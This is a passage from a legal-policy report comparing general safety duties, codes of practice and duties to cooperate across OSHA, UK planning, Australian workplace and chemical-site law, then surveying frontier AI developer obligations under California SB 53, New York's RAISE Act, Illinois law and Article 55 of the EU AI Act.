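Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, dissented. His main objection was that Congress had never given the Department of Labor, which includes OSHA, the power to make this decision, not that SeaWorld lacked notice. He relied on *Pelron*, an earlier case about a chemical manufacturer. There, the commission that hears OSHA disputes had said that an industry's normal activities could not count as a recognised hazard merely because they were dangerous. In his view, close contact with whales was as much a part of SeaWorld's show as tackling is of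 American football. The government accepted that it could not ban tackling, and he thought it had no good explanation for treating the two differently.

The majority read *Pelron* more narrowly, as a case about hazards that an employer cannot prevent. SeaWorld could continue its shows with barriers, and had not claimed that this would reduce its profits. The majority also noted that logging and construction are inherently dangerous, yet OSHA regulates both. It declined to address the football comparison because SeaWorld had not raised it before the commission. That was a legitimate reason, but it remained unclear how to tell which dangers are essential to a business.

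Kavanaugh's objection could apply even if an employer knew exactly what the regulator wanted. A frontier developer might similarly accept that a regulator's order not to train a model was clear, but argue that a general duty to reduce risk did not authorise the order. The legislature would have to state that the regulator could stop training, because better guidance would not give the regulator that power.

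### OSHA's attempt to narrow the clause

In July 2025 OSHA proposed to adopt much of Kavanaugh's reasoning. Under the proposal, *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (Federal Register, 2025), the clause would no longer cover hazards that arise from inherently risky activities integral to a professional or performance-based occupation, if eliminating the hazards would fundamentally alter the activities. OSHA also cited the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 2022 when it blocked OSHA's rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested for Covid-19.

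The proposal is itself rather vague. OSHA did not define the key terms and asked the public to suggest definitions. OSHA estimated that the change would affect about 1,500 workers, mostly performers and athletes. But The Regulatory Review's *Proposed OSHA Rule Is Dangerous for Workers and the Law* points out that the list of affected sectors is not exhaustive, so the Labor Department could extend the exemption to others. Critics quoted in Construction Owners' *OSHA Proposal Targets Protections for “Inherently Risky” Jobs* (2026) think the change could affect hundreds of thousands of workers. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers, stresses that OSHA would still expect reasonable efforts to reduce the risks.

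The proposal has not yet changed the law. AIHA (2025), an association of occupational health specialists, reported that OSHA had extended the comment deadline to November 2025. In June 2026, Sidley's *OSHA Schedules Public Hearings on Deregulatory Proposals* (2026) said that hearings beginning in August would cover the clause. J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026) shows that in July the proposal was still awaiting its hearing and had no date for a final rule. But *Hearing and Post-Hearing Procedures for OSHA's Proposed Deregulatory Rules*, a memorandum of 10 August from the head of OSHA (Keeling, 2026), scheduled four hearings, none of which concerned the clause.

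OSHA still uses the clause for some common dangers. The trade magazine ISHN notes that the agency relies on it to protect workers from heat. National Law Review's *DOL Inspector General Launches Audit of OSHA's Workplace Violence Prevention Efforts* (2026) reports that OSHA also uses it for workplace violence, because the agency still has no specific standard for that danger. Another person's intentional act caused 849 of the 5,486 deaths at work in 2022.

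OSHA has proposed abolishing its lighting standards for construction sites, which would leave the general duty clause as the fallback. The campaign group Public Citizen objects that cases under the clause are harder to prove and use more of the agency's resources, while a specific standard sets out what employers must do.

Congress extended the idea to chemical accidents in 1990. Section 112(r)(1) of the Clean Air Act places a general duty on owners and operators of sites that handle extremely hazardous substances. They must identify the hazards of an accidental release, design and maintain a safe facility, and minimise the consequences of any release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can enforce the duty even if a site holds too little of a substance to come under its detailed accident-prevention rules. Inspectors often compare a site with industry codes, such as those for ammonia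 refrigeration. The duty is broad, but it gives operators more direction than the workplace clause because it specifies three tasks. Congress also barred private citizens from suing to enforce it, so enforcement depends on the EPA.

### What codes add and what they cost

A regulator can make a general duty more precise by publishing a code of practice. The code can change as technology changes, without the legislature having to amend the duty. How much protection a company gets from following the code depends on the code's legal status, which differs between regimes.

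| Regime | If the organisation follows the code or standard | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Approved codes in British workplace safety | This is useful evidence, but the Act does not guarantee that it is enough | The court treats the relevant point as proved unless the employer complied in another way |
| Ofcom's codes under the UK Online Safety Act | The law treats the company as complying with the duty | This is not a breach in itself, but the company must meet the duty in another way |
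| EU standards for high-risk AI systems | The law presumes that the system conforms to the requirements covered | The developer must show that it conforms in another way |

The British workplace approach is stricter, because an employer that follows the code might still have to deal with a danger the code does not mention. The Online Safety Act gives companies more certainty but little legal reason to do more than the code recommends.

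#### The Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires social media companies and other online services to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps to reduce it. Services that children are likely to use have additional duties to protect them. Ofcom, the communications regulator, publishes codes that recommend specific measures. Section 49 treats a company as having complied with a duty if it takes the measures that the relevant code recommends for it. A company can use other measures instead, but must record them and explain how they meet the duty.

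Campaigners, including the Online Safety Act Network, have criticised this safe harbour because a company could find a serious risk in its own assessment and lawfully do nothing if the code recommends no measure for it. The objection is strong, because the risk assessment is supposed to find problems specific to the service. Ofcom can add measures to its codes, and proposed several in June 2025, but it must first gather evidence and consult. Companies can rely on the existing code in the meantime.

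Guidance has still made some vague requirements enforceable. Pornography sites must use "highly effective" age checks, a phrase that could cause long disputes on its own. Ofcom's guidance lists methods that can qualify, such as matching a user's face to photo identification, and rules out simply asking users whether they are adults. In December 2025 Ofcom fined AVS Group, which runs pornography sites, £1 million over inadequate age checks. Two months earlier it had fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer information requests, a breach that is even easier to prove. These early fines don't show whether Ofcom could punish a company that followed the codes but left its users exposed to a serious risk.

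Risk assessments have been harder to get right. Reed and colleagues cite Ofcom's review of the first year, which found that many companies left out important information about governance and did not clearly say who was responsible for the assessment.

Precise wording can also leave gaps in what a regulator covers. When Ofcom investigated X over illegal AI-generated images, it could examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of users encountering them on its platform. It could not investigate the standalone Grok chatbot's creation of such images, because the Online Safety Act regulates services on which users encounter content from other users.

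### How an outcome duty becomes due diligence

Even a duty that appears absolute can become less strict once a regulator publishes guidance. This is largely why Reed and colleagues think that outcome duties in data protection and UK financial services are, in practice, duties of due diligence.

As written, the GDPR looks much stricter. Article 5(2) makes the organisation that decides how to use personal data responsible for complying with the data protection principles and for demonstrating that it has complied. Reed and colleagues argue that an organisation which chooses to use an autonomous AI system therefore can't blame the system for a breach. In the cases they cite, regulators have taken the same view. The French, British, Italian and Greek authorities acted against Clearview AI and treated the company as responsible for its automated collection of faces. The Dutch regulator likewise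 treated the tax authority as responsible for its scoring system.

These cases show that regulators are strict when deciding whether the duty has been breached, and lenient mainly when choosing how to respond. Italy lifted its ban on ChatGPT after about four weeks, once OpenAI had given users more information and more control over their data. In 2023 the British regulator issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap over the company's assessment of the privacy risks of its AI chatbot, My AI. It closed the case the next year, without a fine, after Snap produced a more thorough assessment.

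Enforcement policies reinforce this pattern. The British data protection regulator promises to consider whether an organisation reported its own failure, cooperated and had good accountability systems. But it also reserves the right to use its strongest powers immediately in serious cases. "Due diligence" therefore describes its usual practice better than the limits of the law, and a company that caused a catastrophe could not safely rely on good paperwork to protect it.

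There are good reasons for some leniency. If a regulator penalized careful and reckless companies equally, companies would have less reason to be careful or to report their mistakes.

A regulator must also know enough to write useful guidance. Reed and colleagues found that the British regulators they studied had not yet issued final guidance on autonomous AI. They think companies are reluctant to develop safeguards when they don't know whether the regulator will accept them. But they warn that detailed requirements, such as those in the EU's AI Act, can reduce compliance to box-ticking. A regulator can easily check whether a company ran a required test on a model, but the test will improve safety only if the regulator chose the right one.

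### Meeting the standard and defeating its purpose

Even a precise, measurable standard can fail badly, as the Volkswagen case shows. US law limited how much nitrogen oxide a diesel car could emit, and the EPA checked new models with laboratory tests. Volkswagen installed software that detected these tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them. In ordinary driving, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. The company admitted in 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

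The episode is a warning about what Cary Coglianese, an American law professor, calls performance-based regulation, which specifies a result and lets companies choose how to achieve it. *The Law of the Test* (2017), by Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, shows that Volkswagen was not the first manufacturer to exploit the difference between laboratory tests and driving on the road. In the 1990s, makers of heavy truck engines programmed them to pass the official test but save fuel on long motorway journeys, which increased their emissions. Seven manufacturers settled with the government in 1998, at a cost of about $1 billion.

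Coglianese and Nash's point applies to any duty that depends on a test. A regulator that wants clean air can measure emissions only under particular conditions, so companies have an incentive to concentrate on reducing emissions under those conditions. Similarly, if a law required an AI model to pass a fixed list of safety tests, a developer could train the model to pass them without making it safer in normal use.

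However, passing the laboratory test did not protect Volkswagen. American rules also prohibited "defeat devices", which reduce the effectiveness of emissions controls in conditions that drivers could reasonably be expected to meet in normal use. That prohibition is much less precise than a limit on grams of pollution per mile, because someone has to decide which conditions count as normal and whether an exception applies. Volkswagen could hardly claim it lacked notice, since it had hidden the software from regulators. It pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

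Enforcing the broader rule still depended on someone finding the software. The cars passed the official tests for years before researchers at West Virginia University measured their emissions on the road.

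## Duties on organisations to cooperate

A duty to cooperate can be vaguer than a duty to reduce risk, because "cooperate" could mean anything from answering an email to merging two departments. An inspector can check whether an organisation has taken particular actions, but not whether it is willing to work with others.

| Form of cooperation | What an organisation has to do | What would suggest a breach |
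|---|---|---|
| Notifying | Tell another organisation that something has happened | No message, or a late one |
| Sharing information | Supply facts that the other organisation needs | An unanswered request |
| Consulting | Ask for views before deciding, and consider them | A decision that predates the question |
| Coordinating decisions | Try to make its plans fit with the other's | Plans that clash, with no sign of an attempt to reconcile them |
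| Assisting | Give staff time, money or other help | A refusal of a reasonable request |

Australia's model workplace-safety law, a template that most of the country's states and territories have enacted, defines some duties to cooperate precisely. Under section 39A of Safe Work Australia's *Model WHS Bill* (2025), a business that learns of a serious incident must immediately ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that whoever controls the workplace knows about it. Whoever controls the workplace has the same duty to the business. Section 48 requires an employer consulting workers to share the relevant information, give them a reasonable chance to contribute, take their views into account and tell them the outcome. Documents could prove every step except the third, because an employer can claim to have taken a view into account without having thought about it.

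### Cooperation and agreement

Organisations can cooperate fully and still disagree. A duty to agree would be much harder to enforce than a duty to cooperate, because a party that refuses to sign may have a good reason, and a stubborn party could hold out for better terms. A legislature that needs an agreement therefore has to say who decides if the parties can't reach one.

The Australian model law lets an inspector settle some disputes. If an employer and its workers cannot agree which staff a safety representative should represent, either side can ask for an inspector. The inspector may decide the question, and the law treats the decision as an agreement. But when the negotiation involves several businesses, the inspector can only assist, and any business can withdraw by giving reasonable notice. The drafters seem to have been more reluctant to impose terms on separate businesses than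 on a single employer and its workers.

### Who is to blame when joint work fails

Suppose two firms on one site must cooperate on an evacuation plan. In March the first firm sends a draft. The second asks for floor plans, which the first won't supply without a confidentiality agreement. By December they still have no plan, and each firm has polite emails that appear to show the other caused the delay.

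An inspector can easily see that the plan doesn't exist, but will find it hard to attribute the failure to either firm. If the law punishes both, a firm that tried hard to cooperate is punished for its neighbour's obstruction. If the law requires proof that a particular firm caused the failure, both may escape punishment.

A drafter can reduce this problem by giving each party its own tasks, making one party responsible for the joint result, or letting a third party decide when they cannot agree. The choice largely determines what an enforcer has to prove.

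### The English planning duty

Until March 2026, an English council that failed to cooperate with its neighbours could lose years of work on its local plan, the document that sets out where it will allow homes and other development. Regional plans dealt with housing needs that crossed council boundaries until the government abolished them. In their place, section 110 of the Localism Act 2011 created a duty to cooperate on planning for sustainable development, by inserting section 33A into the Planning and Compulsory Purchase Act 2004.

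Section 33A required councils and certain other public bodies to cooperate "in maximising the effectiveness" of plan preparation. In particular, they had to engage "constructively, actively and on an ongoing basis" on strategic matters, such as development with a significant impact on at least two planning areas.

This wording is soft, but the consequence of a breach was severe. An independent inspector examines every local plan. An inspector who could not reasonably conclude that the council had complied with section 33A had to recommend that the council not adopt the plan. Inspectors could propose changes to fix many other faults, but not this one, because the duty applied to the preparation of the plan, which ended when the council submitted it.

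#### The Sevenoaks plan

Sevenoaks is a district in Kent, just outside London. About 93% of it is Green Belt, where national policy restricts building to stop towns from spreading, and 60% is protected landscape. A government formula put its housing need at 13,960 homes between 2015 and 2035, but the council's proposed plan provided for 10,568.

Mr Justice Dove's *SDC Local Plan High Court Judgement* (2020) describes how the council dealt with the shortfall. The council had met its neighbours regularly since 2015 and had commissioned a joint study of housing need with the two that shared its housing market, Tunbridge Wells and Tonbridge and Malling. The full extent of the shortfall became clear after a consultation that ended on 10 September 2018. In December the council published its proposed plan for a final consultation, without having formally asked either neighbour to take any of the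 shortfall.

In February 2019 a planning inspector visited to give advice. According to his note, the council said that no neighbour was willing to help and that asking would sour relations. He warned that any examiner would look closely at whether the council had met its duty. The council wrote to its neighbours on 11 April to ask for help and submitted the plan on 30 April.

The inspector who examined the plan found that the minutes of the councils' meetings first mentioned addressing the shortfall on 13 March 2019, about seven weeks before Sevenoaks submitted the plan. An earlier note, from April 2018, stated that Sevenoaks was planning to meet its housing need in full. The council included this note twice in its evidence and obtained a corrected version only after the hearings had begun. The corrected version didn't help much, because it recorded that the three councils had been unable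 to have "any meaningful discussion" of unmet need. The councils also signed statements of common ground, which set out where they agreed, but did not complete them until after Sevenoaks had submitted the plan.

The neighbouring councils had not accused Sevenoaks of breaching the duty to cooperate, and described their work together as regular and constructive. But the inspector found a breach, because good relations did not show that the councils had worked on the housing shortfall. She accepted that earlier talks might have changed nothing, but thought it impossible to know because they had not taken place.

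The council sought judicial review, arguing among other things that it already knew its neighbours would refuse, and that the inspector had confused the duty to cooperate with the question of whether the plan was sound. Mr Justice Dove rejected the whole claim in November 2020. He accepted that a council could comply without securing any particular outcome, but held that the duty was "not simply a duty to have a dialogue or discussion". The duty applied to each strategic matter separately, so good work on infrastructure could not make up for a failure on housing.

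He also thought it irrelevant that earlier talks might have led to the same result. In the adaptation case, by contrast, the claimants lost their remedy because a proper assessment had made no difference to the programme. Sevenoaks could not get permission to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Council refused permission to appeal High Court ruling on failure to comply*.

#### What Sevenoaks could not prove

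Another council, Test Valley in Hampshire, had succeeded with a similar argument. It had not asked its neighbours to help with a shortfall in affordable housing. Its inspector excused this because the council's officers had a very clear picture of their neighbours' positions, so a formal request would have been pointless. The High Court upheld that decision.

Sevenoaks had less evidence of what it knew. It said that earlier discussions had ruled out help with even 600 homes, but the inspector found nothing in the minutes to support this. Tonbridge and Malling recalled that the councils had acknowledged at a meeting in September 2018 that it would be difficult to take each other's unmet need. The minutes of that meeting didn't mention this, so poor note-taking may be part of the reason Sevenoaks lost its plan.

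In both cases the court asked only whether the inspector's judgement was rational. This made vague words such as "constructively" much easier to apply, because a specialist interpreted them after weeks of studying the evidence, and a judge did not have to repeat that work.

The examination also avoided much of the attribution problem, because the inspector judged one council's conduct at a time. Under government guidance, a council with an uncooperative neighbour could still submit its plan, but it needed robust evidence of its own efforts to cooperate. The neighbour risked nothing in that examination, although an inspector would eventually examine its plan too. In a 2017 case about St Albans, another judge held that the duty to cooperate continued even after councils had fundamentally disagreed.

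#### Why the government abolished the duty

Peter Fleming, the leader of Sevenoaks council, thought its plan had been treated unfairly. According to KentOnline's *High Court backs planning inspector over Sevenoaks council's Local Plan*, the council had submitted 800 pages of evidence about its work with neighbours. Ministers were already proposing to abolish the duty, which he took as an admission that it was "neither effective nor workable". In *Council considers Local Plan options following court review* (2020), Sevenoaks District Council also complained that the inspector's reasons emerged seven months after submission, although the dates in the judgment show a gap of less than six months.

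Irwin Mitchell's *What we have here, is a failure to cooperate* (2020) reports that the plan for Wealden, in East Sussex, also failed on the duty, at about the same time as Sevenoaks. The council for Bournemouth, Christchurch and Poole withdrew its plan in 2025, and *Local Plan Reforms 2026* (2025), by the property firm Goadsby, gives lack of engagement with neighbours as one reason.

The planning minister, Matthew Pennycook, explained the abolition in *Local plan reforms* (2025), a letter to Paul Morrison, then chief executive of the Planning Inspectorate. He wrote that the duty had led to notable plan failures, partly because inspectors could not lawfully remedy a breach during an examination. Morrison (2025) replied, calling the power to fix such problems "a significant advantage". Regulations removed section 33A on 25 March 2026, according to Planning Portal's *Planning news* (2026).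 The change also covers plans that councils submit under the old system, which they can do until 31 December 2026.

Some people worried that abolishing the duty would let weaker plans through. Joanna Averley (2026), the government's Chief Planner, replied in *Planning Newsletter* that national policy still requires councils to consider their neighbours' unmet needs, and that an inspector can now correct a plan that falls short. The government also wants new strategies covering several councils to distribute housing between them, so that less depends on neighbours volunteering. It had a strong reason to remove anything that caused plans to fail, because it wanted 1.5 million new homes and complete coverage of up-to-date plans (Pennycook, *Reforming Local Plan-Making*, 2025). Its decision to abolish the duty therefore does not prove that the duty had failed to encourage cooperation.

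Parliament has kept a narrower duty for certain public bodies that hold information councils need. A body that receives a notice from a council must do everything the council reasonably requires to help prepare the plan. Draft government guidance, *Issue a requirement to assist notice*, tells councils to use notices only as a last resort and to record their earlier attempts to get the information. A notice should specify what the council needs and why, and should normally set a deadline of 28 days. A body that considers the request unreasonable should reply in writing. It is probably much easier to prove that a body ignored a notice than that it failed to engage "constructively".

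### The Australian workplace duty

When more than one person has a duty over the same safety matter, section 46 of Australia's model law requires each to "consult, co-operate and co-ordinate activities" with all the others, so far as is reasonably practicable. The duty falls on each separately, so a regulator can prosecute one firm for its own failure to do this.

The law doesn't define "consult", "cooperate" or "coordinate" for this purpose. Section 48 sets out four steps for consultation, but they apply only to consulting workers. Breaching the duty is still an offence, with a maximum fine of A$155,000 for a company and A$31,000 for an individual as of July 2024, according to Safe Work Australia's *Model WHS Laws*.

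The first conviction for failing to consult came in South Australia in May 2016. Trainee and Apprentice Placement Service, a non-profit organisation, had placed an apprentice with a construction company without consulting the company about its safety systems. The apprentice was severely injured when guttering he was handling touched live power lines, according to Health and Safety Handbook's *Placement service fined following injury to apprentice*. The organisation pleaded guilty and was fined A$12,000, out of a maximum of A$100,000, as McDade reports in *First WHS conviction for failing to consult* (2016). In the second successful prosecution, in Queensland in November 2017, AW Geotechnical was fined only A$8,000, according to McMaster and O'Sullivan's *Queensland's first successful prosecution for a failure to consult* (2018).

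A 2020 case in New South Wales shows what a duty to consult, cooperate and coordinate can require. Aceline Plumbing charged another firm, Easy Fall, a fee to do roofing work under Aceline's licence. Easy Fall hired a contractor to install gutters, and he told both firms that the job was unsafe. According to Workplace Law's *Consult, co-operate and co-ordinate*, Easy Fall replied that "a man of your calibre should be able to work it out". Aceline gave him no safe method of work. He fell from a makeshift platform two metres high while lifting a 7.5-metre length of steel gutter alone, and needed spinal surgery.

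The court found a separate failure under each verb. Aceline had not consulted the others about the hazards, had not cooperated to put precautions in place and find a second worker, and had not coordinated how they would do the job. Easy Fall's conduct didn't excuse Aceline. The judge set a fine of A$80,000, reduced it by a quarter for the guilty plea, and added A$30,000 because Aceline had not reported the accident.

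The law firm Macpherson Kelley says charges under this duty are relatively uncommon. Mondaq's *First conviction for duty holder's failure to consult with another duty holder* notes that the penalties apply whether or not anyone gets hurt, but the placement service and Aceline cases both followed serious injuries. So did a 2024 case about a quad bike accident, which Brawn and Gaupset discuss in *Consultation obligations in labour hire arrangements*. The first three defendants also pleaded guilty, so their cases are weak evidence of whether a prosecution would succeed against a company that contested what "co-operate" means.

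### Neighbouring chemical sites

A fire at one chemical plant can set off an explosion at the plant next door. Britain's Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 cover this risk at sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. Regulators identify "domino groups" of sites whose closeness could make a major accident more likely or more serious, and tell the operators which sites are in their group.

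The operators must then exchange suitable information, so that each can take account of the overall hazard in its own safety policy and emergency plan. They must also cooperate in informing the public and supplying information to the authority that prepares the emergency plan for the surrounding area.

This duty is narrower than section 46 because the regulations specify why the operators must share the information. Its results should also appear in documents that regulators can inspect. If a plant's emergency plan does not account for a neighbour's chlorine tank, an inspector can ask whether the neighbour supplied the information and whether the plant used it. Breaching safety regulations is an offence under the Health and Safety at Work Act, so either operator could be prosecuted.

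Regulators must also stop a site from operating if its measures for preventing major accidents are seriously deficient. Failing to send a letter to a neighbour would not normally justify that, but it could be part of a wider failure.

It is unclear how much the duty adds in practice. In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, where several companies operated, and the explosion injured more than 40 people. Investigators found that supervisors had too little information about fuel arriving through pipelines they did not control. In 2010 courts fined five companies for safety failures and pollution, but not for withholding information from a neighbour. After an accident, prosecutors can usually bring broader charges that are easier to prove.

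### Shared responsibility for a tall building

The Building Safety Act 2022 followed the fire at Grenfell Tower in west London, which killed 72 people in 2017. At the public inquiry, most of the companies that had worked on the tower's refurbishment blamed each other.

In England, the Act's duties for occupied buildings cover blocks of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. Anyone who owns the common parts, or has a legal obligation to repair them, is an "accountable person". A block can have several; for example, a freeholder might own the outer walls while a management company looks after the corridors. Each must assess the risks of fire spreading and of structural failure in its part of the building, and take all reasonable steps to control them. They must also cooperate and coordinate with each other.

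The Act deals with the attribution problem in two ways. First, a tribunal can settle disputes about who is accountable for which part of a building. Second, one party, usually whoever is responsible for the structure and exterior, becomes the "principal accountable person", who must register the building and prepare a report on the safety of the whole building. The regulator therefore knows whom to ask first if the report omits something, such as the corridors.

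The Building Safety Regulator can serve a compliance notice on an accountable person who breaches these duties, and disobeying the notice is a crime. In serious cases a tribunal can appoint a manager to take over. These duties took full effect only in January 2024, so courts have had little time to say what the cooperation clause requires.

The regulator's approval matters more before residents move in than afterwards. Builders of a new tall block need approval before they start construction, and a completion certificate before anyone moves in. The application for approval must include a plan for how the designers and contractors will cooperate and share information, so the regulator can ask about cooperation while the developer still needs its approval. Once people live in a building, the regulator can refuse a certificate for its safety management, but the refusal doesn't force residents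 to leave.

### What made some duties enforceable

| | English planning, until March 2026 | Australian workplaces | British chemical sites | Tall buildings in England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core wording | Engage "constructively, actively and on an ongoing basis" | "Consult, co-operate and co-ordinate activities" | Exchange suitable information about hazards | Cooperate and coordinate with other accountable persons |
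| Likely evidence of breach | Minutes and letters with no timely discussion of a shared problem | No contact about a hazard or the method of work | Safety documents that ignore a neighbour's hazards | Gaps or conflicts between the parties' safety arrangements |
| Enforcer | Planning inspector | Workplace-safety regulator, through the courts | Safety and environmental regulators | Building Safety Regulator |
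| Main sanction | Inspector must recommend against adopting the plan | Fine | Notice or prosecution | Compliance notice, then prosecution |

The planning duty had some of the vaguest wording in the table but the most reliable sanction. It was enforceable mainly because of the setting in which it applied. Sevenoaks knew which neighbours it had to approach, and the subject was a shortfall that both sides could count. The council had to produce its records for an inspector, who could not overlook a breach she found. The Scottish flood bodies also had to cooperate with identifiable partners, but a flood plan could take effect without anyone deciding whether they had done so.

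Even when a duty to cooperate is worded generally, it matters that an organisation can tell whom it must cooperate with and on what. The Australian placement service knew which company would supervise its apprentice and knew that it needed to discuss site safety with that company. A duty to cooperate "with industry on safety" would let a company choose easy partners and easy subjects, and then report that it had cooperated.

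Records help an enforcer only if they show what each party did and when. Minutes that read "housing was discussed" prove very little. A dated request and reply would have shown the Sevenoaks inspector who had asked for help, how early, and who had refused.

Making approval depend on cooperation removes the need for a prosecution, because the applicant has to satisfy the regulator before it can proceed. But this puts pressure only on organisations that want approval. A neighbour with nothing to gain can ignore the applicant's letters, so a separate duty to respond is probably needed, like the one public bodies now have when they receive a planning notice.

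The planning duty also shows that the consequence of a breach can be too severe. Once a council had submitted its plan, it could not repair a breach, even by holding the missing talks. If inspectors had been able to pause the examination and order those talks, councils might have faced most of the same pressure to cooperate without having to start again after a breach.

### Minutes without joint effort

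A duty to cooperate may just produce paperwork. For example, 19 days before Sevenoaks council submitted its plan, it wrote to its neighbours and formally asked, "for the sake of completeness", whether they could take any of its unmet need. It had already finished consulting on a plan that assumed they would not.

The council's paperwork was not enough, however, because the inspector looked at whether the request came early enough to affect the plan. An enforcer who checks the order of events can detect some token cooperation without knowing anyone's motives.

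After the ruling, a well-advised council could send the same letter a year earlier and receive the same refusal. Even that might have helped Sevenoaks, by giving it time to reconsider how much Green Belt to release, as Tonbridge and Malling had done when it set aside about 160 hectares for homes. But a council's minutes cannot prove that it reconsidered with an open mind.

The objection is weaker for notification and information sharing. A chemical company that grudgingly tells its neighbour about a chlorine tank has still given the neighbour the information it needs to plan an evacuation. Consultation and coordination depend much more on good faith, so a legislature that needs a joint decision may do better to appoint someone to make it. That is the intention behind the new English housing strategies.

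Formal demands may also damage informal relationships. Sevenoaks gave this risk as its reason for not asking earlier. That was a poor excuse for avoiding the most important issue between the councils, but organisations may well write less frankly if they expect an inspector to read their letters.

### Commercial rivals

Few of these duties require competitors to work closely together. Councils do not compete for customers, although Sevenoaks and its neighbours each had a political reason to want new homes built elsewhere. The owners of different parts of a tower may argue about who pays for repairs, but they all lose if it burns down. Aceline and Easy Fall did similar work and could have been competitors, but a contract gave them a shared interest on this job.

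Chemical sites are the nearest exception, since neighbouring operators may sell the same products. But they mostly have to exchange information about what could explode, leak or burn, and a company can describe those hazards without revealing its prices or customers. Safety information may be harder to separate from commercial secrets when the dangerous thing is also the product, as with an advanced AI model. AI developers would also have to consider antitrust law, which restricts some agreements between competitors. A legislature that wants rivals to cooperate would therefore need to be much more specific than section 33A or section 46 about what they must share.

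## What frontier AI laws and bills require of developers

California, New York and Illinois require each large frontier developer to publish and follow a safety framework, which is its own account of how it assesses and limits severe risks. American states have so far avoided giving these developers a general duty to reduce risk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around this approach. The EU's AI Act goes further by also requiring developers to mitigate the risks.

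### California

The main duties in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) fall on companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework.

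The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations the developer applies, its use of outside assessors and its security for unreleased model weights. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of a listed kind, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

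The Act does not state how low that risk must be. A developer that set its thresholds very high, described them honestly and followed its own rules would comply, even if most outside experts thought the thresholds were reckless.

Besides requiring disclosure, SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework." Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty. A company can therefore write what Reid calls operational duties for itself, and the state can then enforce them. The company can also change these duties. If the change is material, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to accept the justification.

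The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer whose framework rules out releasing a certain kind of model until named safeguards are in place risks a penalty if it breaks that commitment, while one that promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards" faces little risk. British ministers have a similar incentive to choose vague objectives for climate adaptation.

The other duties are more specific. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The Act also protects employees who report violations or serious dangers.

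A general duty appears only in the Act's introductory findings, which say that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. The operative sections do not require due care, and the penalty section does not mention it.

### New York and Illinois

New York came closer to a general duty. The version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned a large developer from releasing a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after the legislature agreed to change it. In her accompanying memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

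The replacement, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the ban, so New York removed its version of an adequacy duty before anyone could test it. The new text closely follows California's wording, but the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the maximum penalties also fell, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

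New York added a specialist office within its financial regulator. The office can make rules and require developers to publish or report more information. Developers must also file a disclosure statement with it and pay towards its costs. In California a developer can set its own reasonable schedule for reporting on internal use, but in New York the office must agree to any schedule other than every three months. None of these provisions clearly allows the office to reject a framework as too weak.

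Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, was the first state law to require annual audits by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). An earlier, engrossed version of the bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) describes how the audits would work. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and payment couldn't depend on the findings. The auditor would see unredacted documents and report on whether the developer had "substantially complied". The developer would then publish a redacted copy of the report.

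The audits confirm that companies comply with their own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. An auditor could discover that a company had skipped a test it promised to run, but an auditor who thought the test was useless would have no statutory reason to fail the company.

### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It imposes four duties:

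- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level";
- track and report serious incidents without undue delay; and
- ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The second duty is the closest in current AI law to the invented duty to reduce the risk of catastrophe. It concerns the risk itself, not the company's account of it. It has no qualifier such as "so far as reasonably practicable", and it sets no amount by which the developer must reduce the risk.

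A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. A developer that signs the code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while one that doesn't must show the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. Signatories commit to write a safety framework and to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They set their own criteria for what is acceptable, but must justify them to the Commission's AI Office.

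The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company that its framework duty covers, although a company could commit several violations. The Commission can also require mitigations or restrict a model's sale if its own evaluation of the model raises serious and substantiated concerns.

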